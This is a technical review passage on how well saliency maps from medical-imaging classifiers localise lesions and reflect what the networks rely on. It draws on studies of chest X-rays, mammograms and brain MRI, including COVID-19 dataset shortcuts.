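### The case that the features really change

Some researchers think that robust networks have clearer maps because they have learned different features. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues observed that the maps of adversarially trained networks follow structures that people recognise, which prompted the work of Etmann and colleagues. Han and colleagues interpret their own results as evidence that adversarial training selects features close to those that experts consider meaningful.

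The argument starts from the robust and non-robust features that Rodriguez and colleagues used in their explanation. Adversarial training makes the non-robust features unreliable, because the attacker reverses them in every batch, so the network has to learn from robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues supported this idea in 2019 by changing the data instead of the training method. Rodriguez and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that networks that learn from robust features become harder to attack, even with standard training.

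Accuracy can fall after adversarial training, which is further evidence that the training changes what the network uses. If it only removed meaningless speckle from the gradient, accuracy on ordinary images should not fall. Han and colleagues found that it fell significantly on the two smaller collections, the knee and lung scans, when they used one set of batch-normalisation settings. They suggest that the network had become less sensitive to fragile but useful cues. Rodriguez and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in the experiment that gave ResNet-50 more focused maps.

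This argument is weaker for the networks with the highest-rated maps. With two sets of settings, the maps were much better than with standard training, but Han and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC. This result is consistent with either explanation.

The two sides also mean different things by "using" a feature. One means that the network is sensitive to small changes in the feature, and the other means that the label depends on it. In the experiment with two blocks, the standard network was sensitive to small changes in the square, and adversarial training removed that sensitivity, so in the first sense the clearer map reflects a real change in the network. But the label depended on the digit both before and after training, and blanking the square made almost no difference. A hospital that wants to know whether a network needs the lesion to make its diagnosis is asking about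 the second sense, and a change in the gradient map does not show whether the diagnosis depends on the lesion.

Radiologists clearly preferred the maps from Han and colleagues' network with two sets of settings, but the network did not generalise better to X-rays from another institution. One might have expected it to if clearer maps meant greater reliance on the disease. It performed about as well as the standard network overall, but slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. Han and colleagues point to differences in brightness between the two collections and to the larger amount of data that robust training needs.

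## Does a map that falls on the lesion show that the network uses the lesion?

Rodriguez and colleagues judged by eye whether a map fell on the disease. Researchers who have an expert's outline of the lesion can instead score how well the map matches it. But this score only compares the map with the outline. Measuring how much the network depends on the lesion requires changing the image. Studies from 2026 made both kinds of measurement on brain scans and mammograms, and found that a map's position was an unreliable guide to what the network depended on.

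### Scoring where a map falls

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the simplest localisation score, the pointing game. They take the highest point of the map and count a hit if it lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it. The score is the percentage of hits, and the rest of the map does not affect it.

A second score is the share of saliency inside the lesion, which is the sum of the map's values within the outline divided by the sum over the whole image. This score uses the entire map, so faint speckle across the image lowers it even if the peak is in the right place. Using either score means assuming that the outline contains all the evidence a network could properly use. Neither score involves running the network again once the map exists.

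Both scores also depend on chance. Zhang and colleagues used two photograph collections. Always pointing at the centre of the picture, which requires no network, hit the object 69.5% of the time on one collection and 27.7% on the other. One saliency method scored 68.1% on the first collection, slightly less than pointing at the centre.

In mammograms, the chance level varies with the size of the lesion. Jaheen counts a hit if the peak lies within 5 mm of the outline. For a round lesion 10 mm across, this margin doubles the width of the target and quadruples its area, to about 3.1 cm². The median dense breast in his data covers 159 cm² of the image, so a random point would hit this target about 2% of the time. For a lesion 30 mm across, it would do so about 8% of the time.

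The share of saliency has the same problem, and Jaheen corrects for it with a score called the energy lift. If the lesion has a share E of the saliency and a share π of the breast's area, the energy lift is essentially

log₂ [ (E / π) / ((1 − E) / (1 − π)) ].

The formula compares saliency per unit area inside the lesion with that in the rest of the breast. A uniform map scores 0 whatever the lesion's size, and the score rises by one bit each time the ratio doubles. The table below applies the formula to two invented lesions.

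| | Small lesion | Large lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast's area | 2% | 20% |
| Share of the saliency | 10% | 30% |
| Saliency per unit of area, compared with the background | 5.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Energy lift | 2.4 bits | 0.8 bits |

The map of the large lesion has three times the raw share, but the map of the small lesion is clearly better relative to chance. The median lesion in Jaheen's data covers only 1.3% of the breast, so even a good map may have a low raw share.

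The correction isn't perfect, because small lesions can still reach higher scores than large ones. Jaheen mixes 1% of a uniform map into each map to keep the score finite, which also limits it to about 12.3 bits for the small lesion in the table and 9.0 for the large one. Jaheen therefore also adjusts for lesion size when he compares groups of patients.

### Saliency maps against radiologists

Experts disagree about where a lesion ends, so a map's score is more informative when compared with another expert's score. For a study of seven saliency methods and three network architectures, published in 2022, two radiologists outlined ten findings on a test set of 668 CheXpert chest X-rays. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark.

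The main score was overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Keeping only the values above a threshold turned each map into an outline. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its overlap with the reference outlines, averaged over the ten findings, was 24.0% lower than the benchmark radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%). In the pointing game, it scored 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%).

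The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 65.9% lower. Maps generally did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular, partly because of their low resolution. A Grad-CAM map with 14 × 14 cells, stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, has cells about 143 pixels across. If a nodule fills a quarter of one cell and the map marks exactly that cell, the overlap is 0.25.

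Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, partial lung collapse and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but it never significantly beat them in the pointing game. The radiologists' highest overlap with the reference outlines was 0.72, for an enlarged heart, so overlap is a rough measure even for people.

Accuracy did not reliably predict where the map would fall. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the networks had an AUC of 0.969, one of the highest among the ten categories. Yet Grad-CAM's highest point was on the device only 35.5% of the time, while radiologists located the device more than 90% of the time.

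These maps were also averages over many saved copies of the network. Maps from the best single copy had lower overlap on all ten findings, which fits the earlier evidence that separately trained copies give different maps. Comparing one copy of CBR-LargeT with one copy of ResNet-50 would probably understate how well either network's maps can localise disease.

A low localisation score could mean that the network relies on something other than the disease and the map correctly shows this, that the network uses the disease and the map misses it, or that both are at fault. The score cannot distinguish these cases. High scores are ambiguous too, because a map can land on a lesion just because the lesion is conspicuous or in a common place. In the chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, a single average mask localised disease better than most saliency methods.

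### Scoring what the network uses

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected to localisation scores because such scores can penalise a correct map. If a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a correct map should highlight the road, but a score based on the car's outline would be lower as a result. They proposed two faithfulness scores that don't use an outline.

For the deletion score, the researcher removes pixels from most to least salient and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. A good map ranks the important pixels first, so the probability drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion score, the researcher starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. With a good map, the probability rises quickly and the area is large.

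Both scores assume that the probability changes because evidence was removed or restored, not because the altered image looks strange. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might mistake an oval region restored on a plain background for a balloon. They used blur for insertion to reduce this problem. For deletion they used a constant colour, because networks were good at filling in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

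#### A leak through the shape of the hole

Some researchers address the strange look of altered images by training a new network on them. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in this approach. Suppose the label depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can infer the label from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the map appears to have missed the object.

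They measured the leak on small everyday photographs in ten classes. An 18-layer ResNet given only the positions of the removed pixels reached almost 80% accuracy with one saliency method, compared with about 85% with the full images. The same leak may have affected the retraining test of Shah and colleagues on everyday photographs, though not their experiment that blanked a known block.

Rong and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the neighbours are missing too, it solves the averaging equations together. It then adds a little noise to make the filled-in areas harder to recognise. ROAD tests the original network without retraining it.

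A good saliency map should score well whether the researcher removes the most important pixels first or the least important first, so the two orders should rank saliency methods similarly. When Rong and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two rankings of eight methods had a correlation of about 0. With ROAD's way of filling in pixels, the correlation rose to about 0.6, which is one sign that ROAD's approach helps.

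ROAD still relies on averages of neighbouring pixels looking natural and containing none of the original evidence. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD score, although blurring cannot add information about the network. CBR-LargeT's large filters probably make its gradient maps smoother than ResNet-50's, which could raise its ROAD score even if the maps are no more informative.

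#### Testing reliance on the lesion itself

Deletion, insertion and ROAD test the map's ranking of the pixels, so they don't show whether the influential pixels belong to the disease. Jaheen's lesion-specific reliance test instead fills in the lesion and compares the resulting fall in the score with the fall when other regions of the breast are filled in.

Before comparing the drops in score, Jaheen rescales each network's scores to match its actual error rates. Otherwise, a network whose scores were all twice as large would appear to rely twice as much on the lesion.

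This test assumes that the filled-in tissue looks plausible and that the outline includes all of the lesion. The result can also be close to zero for a network that uses the lesion, if a second lesion or a shortcut is enough to produce the full score.

### A faithfulness test that failed to tell maps from chance

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined how the choice of replacement affects deletion tests on breast MRI. Its transformer network classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. On 116 test scans, the network's accuracy was 57%, and its AUC for malignant scans was 0.81.

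They removed patches by replacing them with black, with white, or with the darkest value in that scan, or by attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the network's calculation. Masking is possible because a transformer handles an image as separate patches. The table gives the deletion scores for three of their methods and for removal in random order. Lower scores are better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
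|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout tracks how information passes between patches and weights it by gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful. With black patches, none of the maps did much better than a random order, probably because the black value was far outside the range in the scans and so disrupted the network wherever the patches were. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat the random order. A researcher who had tried only black patches might have concluded that the maps were worthless.

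Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout always took the top two places, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The more serious problem is that one common replacement almost hid the difference between an informative map and no map.

They also found that it matters which class a map is for. Grad-CAM normally explains one class, such as "malignant". When they averaged its maps over the three classes, the deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for a random order. A comparison of two networks should therefore use maps for the same class. Rodriguez's dissertation compares chest X-ray maps for CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50 that were for different classes.

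The study covers one dataset and one network of moderate accuracy, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Its best removal method also cannot be used on CBR-LargeT or ResNet-50, because a convolutional network needs a value in every pixel.

### Moving the map onto the tumour

Akter and colleagues tested directly whether better localisation brings better faithfulness. They used 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, each showing a meningioma, a glioma or a pituitary tumour. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without an extra training term that rewards the network if flipping or cropping an image changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The term doesn't use the tumour outlines. The results are averages over five splits of the patients.

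| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Hits in the pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved for all three types of tumour. Of the three faithfulness scores, insertion improved, deletion got worse, and the third, which removes whole regions at a time, did not change. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness.

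The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, as we would expect if the extra term had made the network more confident on all altered images without changing how well the maps ranked the pixels. These scores depend on the network as well as the map, so to compare two networks, each must also be scored with pixels removed in random order, as Poolpol and colleagues did. Akter and colleagues did not report such a score.

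The results for individual tumour types raise the same difficulty. The ordinary network had a deletion score of 0.07 and an insertion score of 0.43 for pituitary tumours, compared with 0.69 and 0.96 for meningiomas. The deletion scores suggest that the pituitary maps were much more faithful than the meningioma maps, but the insertion scores suggest the opposite. A simpler explanation is that the network tends to label a heavily altered scan as a meningioma, whatever the map highlights.

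Accuracy and localisation also differed widely for pituitary tumours. The ordinary network identified 94.87% of them, but the map's highest point was on the tumour only 7.13% of the time, and the tumour received 3.21% of the saliency. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a network can predict the type of tumour in this collection from other information, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The maps could miss the tumour because the network uses that information, or because the maps themselves are bad. The raw scores are also not adjusted for the tumours' small size.

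These results come from one saliency method, one architecture and one random seed. The differences in faithfulness are also about as large as the variation between patient splits. The study gives no reason to think that the extra term made the maps less faithful, but the large gain in localisation is not evidence that it made them more faithful.

Training can target the outline more directly. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained chest X-ray networks with a penalty that pushes Grad-CAM maps towards boxes drawn by radiologists. They call the resulting agreement "spatial faithfulness", but it is what this report calls localisation. Because the penalty rewards maps that fall in the box, a map's position after such training is weaker evidence of how the network reached its diagnosis. They also note that the boxes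 are coarse and can contain a lot of normal tissue.

### What 1,345 mammograms add

Jaheen's study measures chance-corrected localisation, faithfulness and the network's reliance on the lesion, so it is more informative than studies that measure only one or two of these. It tests whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. The main analysis uses 1,345 malignant views from 751 patients.

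Jaheen trained three architectures, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T, to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. He trained each on five splits of the patients, so that every view had maps from networks whose training data excluded that patient. The average AUC was 0.79. The maps came from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

Grad-CAM's highest point hit 58% of the cancers in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense ones. A random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance hits do not explain the difference. The table shows the gap for each measure, with negative numbers meaning a lower score in dense breasts. The adjusted gap compares cases that are similar in lesion type, lesion size and other factors.

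| Measure | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lift, Grad-CAM (bits) | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Energy lift, Integrated Gradients (bits) | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Energy lift, occlusion (bits) | −1.27 | −0.56 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 |
| Lesion-specific reliance (logit units) | −0.34 | −0.24 |

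Much of the raw gap came from differences in lesion type. Clusters of calcium specks were more common in dense breasts, and maps for these clusters scored 1.81 bits lower than maps for solid lumps. The same network could therefore get very different localisation scores on two datasets with different mixes of lesions.

#### Is it the image or the network?

Jaheen used two controls to find out where the gap came from. The first was a map made from the image alone, without the network, which marks small spots that are brighter than their surroundings. Its energy lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, because lesions stand out less there. This is about half of Grad-CAM's raw gap of 0.86 bits. The gap was larger with all three saliency methods than with the image-only map, but after correction for multiple tests, the difference was statistically significant only for occlusion.

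For the second control, he replaced the learned weights with random ones. The gap between dense and non-dense breasts disappeared for Grad-CAM. It also disappeared for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, the only network on which he tried it. The original gap therefore came at least partly from what the networks had learned.

The reliance test supports this. Filling in the lesion had less effect in dense breasts, so the networks did rely less on the cancers there. The maps' worse localisation in dense breasts was therefore a correct sign of lower reliance on the lesion.

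But the agreement was weaker among similar cases. After adjustment, about 70% of the gap in reliance remained, while the gap in energy lift shrank to less than a fifth for Grad-CAM and vanished for Integrated Gradients. Someone looking only at those two scores would have missed most of the difference in reliance. This evidence is tentative, because the adjusted reliance result was exploratory and its confidence interval ran from −0.46 to −0.02. Some of the gap in hits also remained, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

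Jaheen tested the maps' faithfulness by removing pixels with ROAD. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the most salient pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least salient first. Nearly all the maps were faithful by this standard, even though Grad-CAM's highest point missed more than half of the cancers in dense breasts. But the standard is low, because the least salient parts of a breast may be plain fat, and a map that marked any bright tissue might pass.

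#### Architectures and training runs

Only occlusion's adjusted gap, −0.56 bits, remained significant in Jaheen's main test, and it depended heavily on one architecture. The gap was −1.19 bits for EfficientNet, −0.52 for ConvNeXt and −0.07 for ResNet-50. Without EfficientNet, the average was −0.27 bits, and the confidence interval included zero. When Jaheen let the effect of case mix differ between saliency methods, the model fitted the data better and no method had a significant gap.

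He then trained the networks with two more random seeds and made new Grad-CAM maps. The adjusted gaps varied as much between seeds as between architectures, with a standard deviation of 0.19 bits in both cases. But EfficientNet's gap was negative with every seed, from −0.25 to −0.41 bits, so repeated training can show that a result is not just an accident of one training run.

These figures describe the gap between two groups of patients, not overall localisation, so they don't provide an error bar for comparing CBR-LargeT with ResNet-50. But they make it hard to trust such a comparison if it uses only one training run, one architecture of each size or one saliency method.

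### How position and reliance come apart

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new method related to Grad-CAM, points out that localisation can mislead. A map can fall on the target while the network uses something nearby, and a faithful map can miss the target because the network relies on context.

#### On the lesion, but the diagnosis rests elsewhere

A map can fall on the lesion even when the network doesn't use the lesion, because the map can be wrong. XRAI, for example, localised disease best in the study by Arun and colleagues but failed their weight test. Poolpol and colleagues found that most of their methods marked the lesion in malignant scans when explaining a particular class, but differed considerably in the deletion test. Maps that agree on the lesion may therefore not reflect the network equally well.

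Even a perfectly accurate map can fall on the lesion when the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. Suppose an X-ray is divided into 41 equal patches, and the score for pneumonia is the sum of their contributions. The patch with the lesion contributes 1 and each of the others contributes 0.2, so the total is 9. If the network diagnoses pneumonia whenever the score is above 5, it would make the same diagnosis without the lesion's contribution, because the other patches add up to 8.

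An occlusion map of this network peaks on the lesion, so it scores a hit in the pointing game. The lesion gets five times as much saliency as any other patch, an energy lift of 2.3 bits. But filling in the lesion lowers the score only from 9 to 8. The other patches together contribute that 8, which is enough to keep the diagnosis the same. They might contain a faint pattern left by a particular scanner.

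Removing the lesion lowers the score by 1 here, and removing another patch lowers it by 0.2, so lesion-specific reliance would be 0.8. A positive result shows that the lesion affects the score more than a typical region of the same size does, but not that the diagnosis depends on it. To establish that, a researcher also has to check whether removing the lesion changes the diagnosis.

#### Off the lesion, for a good reason

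Doctors also use evidence outside the lesion. They judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the chest's, so the edges of the chest are relevant even though an outline of the heart excludes them. One sign of a collapsed lung is that the normal pattern of lung tissue is missing near the chest wall. A network that used these signs could be making the diagnosis properly even if its map spread well beyond the expert's outline.

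A map that highlights a chest drain would get the same low localisation score as one that highlights a legitimate sign outside the outline, and only someone who knows the medicine can tell which is which. This is a particular problem for the claim that ResNet-50's scattered maps showed attention to irrelevant areas. Without a test of what happens when those areas change, the scatter might reflect valid context, a shortcut or noise in the gradient.

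### What a localisation score can support

A localisation score is direct evidence of how useful a map is for finding disease. If a hospital wants to direct a radiologist to a suspicious area, whether the map marks that area matters much more than whether it fully explains the network's calculation. For this use, the map should be compared with another radiologist, a network trained to find the lesion, and a simple guess based on where lesions usually are. By those standards, the chest X-ray maps were mediocre, and they were worst for small lesions, where help would be most valuable.

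Localisation can also help researchers decide what to test. If maps repeatedly miss the lesion, as they did with the pituitary tumours, researchers have a reason to fill in the lesion and check whether the diagnosis changes. In Jaheen's data, the network relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, where the maps were also weaker, so this kind of test would have found a real difference.

A fair comparison of how well saliency maps from two networks of different sizes locate a lesion would use the same images, the same class and several trained copies of each network, and would correct the scores for chance. If CBR-LargeT's maps then fell on the lesion more often than ResNet-50's, that would show only that the maps differ. Showing that CBR-LargeT relied more on the lesion would still require altering the lesion and comparing how each network's diagnoses changed.

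## Can saliency maps reveal shortcuts or predict failure at another hospital?

A saliency map could be useful as a warning even if it can't prove that a network relies on the lesion. If the map of a chest X-ray is brightest over a letter in the corner, someone should find out why. Maps have helped researchers find real shortcuts, but mostly when they already had a good idea what was wrong. In tests on new data, networks with better-placed maps often did not perform better.

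### How maps helped to expose COVID-19 shortcuts

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the data made the task too easy. The positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. Developers often combine sources to help a network generalise, but Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023), in *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification*, point out that this also introduces unintended differences.

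DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital and 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites. They made a second dataset in which all the X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained copies of DenseNet-121 on each dataset and tested them on both. They reported AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the training dataset, but 0.76 or 0.70 on the other dataset, depending on which one was used for training. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance.

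To find out why, they made maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. They used real X-rays of patients without COVID-19 as baselines instead of a black image. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

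They checked these suspicions in two ways. First, they trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed how cloudy the lungs were, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed letters and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label, so they must have used some of the changed features, though this doesn't show which ones.

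In a second, more specific check, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive images. The table gives the networks' outputs as log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%, and the probabilities calculated from them.

| Edit | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
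|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray, with letters from the positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Positive X-ray, with letters from the negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.7% |
| Negative X-ray, with the shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

All three changes were significantly larger than those from 1,000 random patches of the same size. The letters alone raised one patient's predicted chance of disease from about one in a million to one in two. But none of the edits quite reversed a diagnosis, so the networks must also have used other cues.

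This is the best case for saliency maps that I know of in medical imaging. The maps suggested particular shortcuts, including an unexpected one, the position of the shoulders, and editing the images confirmed them. But the researchers already knew that the data were badly confounded, and the maps helped to explain a failure that the test on the other dataset had already shown.

Revealing shortcuts also took many maps. In a 2021 account by the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek warned that a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images. Rodriguez's dissertation shows one medical image per network and dataset.

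Testing at another hospital can also miss shortcuts, which is a good reason to look for them directly. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, about as well on outside images as on images from the same source as their training data. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

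### What people conclude from the maps alone

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can judge a network from saliency maps alone. They wrote a caption on each photograph in a set of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in the others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They trained one network on each set and tested it on photographs without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have been using the picture, so the researchers knew roughly whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption.

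Fifty people recruited online then judged maps from two of the networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random words. For each task, they saw four images with maps made by either Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

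For taxis, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but people who saw the maps of the network trained with correct captions thought the caption mattered more. Whenever people reached the right answer using one mapping method, they did not reach it using the other, so someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't have known which method to trust.

One possible reason is that people notice brightness, while a cue's total importance also depends on its area. Suppose a caption covers 2% of an image and scores 1 per pixel, while a taxi covers 30% and scores 0.1 per pixel. The caption stands out more, but the taxi's total score is 1.5 times as large.

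The participants weren't doctors, and Kim and colleagues were proposing a rival to saliency maps. Still, the task was easier in one important way than auditing a medical network, because there were only two cues, in different places, and the researchers had told participants what both were.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

An auditor usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Accuracy may not reveal it, because a network's reliance on a shortcut is hard to detect when the test images resemble the training images (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023, *Right for the Wrong Reason*). To find out whether explanations do better, researchers plant a shortcut and check whether the explanation reveals it.

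Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays for estimating a child's stage of development, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. As one shortcut, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts in the hand X-rays were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They used ResNet-50 and a six-layer network modelled on a smaller relative of CBR-LargeT.

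To decide whether a network had learned a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the shortcut. This test didn't rely on the maps. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

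They then compared maps using SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag marks only the tag. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, compared with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
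| Normal network, compared with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps of X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the network didn't. For gradient maps the values were close, at 0.65 and 0.56 respectively. A tag has sharp edges, which some methods highlight regardless of what the network has learned. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that the network used it when it didn't.

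The last row covers an auditor who doesn't suspect the tag and happens to look only at X-rays without one. No map can highlight a tag that isn't there, so the auditor would have to notice something else odd about the map. Guided Backpropagation gave very similar maps for the two networks. The other methods gave rather different ones, but maps from two copies of the same network can differ by as much, and a hospital will rarely have a normal copy for comparison.

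Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, people who hadn't been warned about shortcuts gave a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The median rating with maps was also 3 among people who had been warned about possible shortcuts.

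Only the group that had received the warning and used Kim and colleagues' method rejected it, with a median of 2. That method measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user has to name in advance.

Other researchers are more optimistic. Sun and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in chest X-rays, then tested five methods for explaining a trained network and one classifier designed to explain itself. The self-explaining classifier and SHAP, which is based on a cost-sharing rule from economics, did best, and the researchers judged that both could reliably identify faulty behaviour. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some explanations may work even for unknown shortcuts.

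These results conflict less than they appear to. Researchers who plant a shortcut know what it is, so they can check whether an explanation responds to it. An explanation can pass that test and still be of little use to someone who has to notice the shortcut without being told about it.

### Cues with no location

All the saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried had difficulty revealing the blurred-background shortcut, even when the researchers knew about it. Unlike a tag, which is in one place, blur is a property of a whole region. A heat map shows where a score comes from, but not which property of the image produced it.

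For example, suppose a row of ten pixels has the values 2, 2, 6, 6, 2, 2, 6, 6, 2, 2, where the first pair of 6s is a rib and the second is a lesion. The network measures sharpness by summing the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In absolute value, the gradient map is 8 on the rib, the lesion and the pixels beside them, and 0 at the two ends of the row. A viewer would think that the network had examined the rib and the lesion, when it had only measured the image's sharpness.

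If the network measured average brightness instead, every pixel would have the same gradient, so no region would stand out on the saliency map. In both cases, a better test would be to blur or brighten the whole image slightly and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Cues like these occur in real data, where contrast and sharpness vary with the X-ray machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found a way to look for them without heat maps. They divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two random halves and changed the sharpness of one half. Only sharpness separated the halves, so a network that learned to tell them apart had to be using it. They trained another network the same way to detect contrast.

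They then applied these networks to collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If sharpness and contrast are unrelated to the diagnosis, the networks should separate positive from negative images no better than chance, with an AUC near 0.5. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. On COVIDx, a widely used public collection, they were 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast.

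A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out images from the same collection, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three others. A network trained on X-rays from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan had an AUC of 0.78 on its own held-out images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. Contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop for COVIDx, which may contain other shortcuts. The method can find only the cues that someone has thought to test, but it can reveal potential shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network.

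Some researchers have nevertheless used saliency maps to rule out this kind of cue. Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect COVID-19 on CT scans from 12 Japanese emergency centres and examined the maps by eye. The maps highlighted the hazy patches typical of the disease, and the researchers concluded that the networks were unlikely to have overfitted to particular hospitals or scanners. But their software had already cropped the scans around the lungs, which left little else to highlight, and a scanner's texture would also appear inside the lungs. Their external test, with AUCs of 0.958 and 0.953 for the two networks, is much better evidence.

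Saliency maps can also be well placed when the data are biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that a chest X-ray network's heat maps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but they also found signs that the network's results still depended on the source of the images.

### Steering the map to improve the network

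If a saliency map that highlights the wrong region is a sign of poor generalisation, training the network to highlight the right one might improve its performance at other hospitals. Researchers are still developing this idea. *LVLM Aided Alignment of Task Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, 2026) uses a large vision-language model, which handles both text and images, to compare a small network's explanations with an expert's description of the relevant features. The method then uses this assessment to correct the network.

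Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, directly tested whether saliency maps highlight the right region in networks that generalise well. They expected so at first but came to doubt it.

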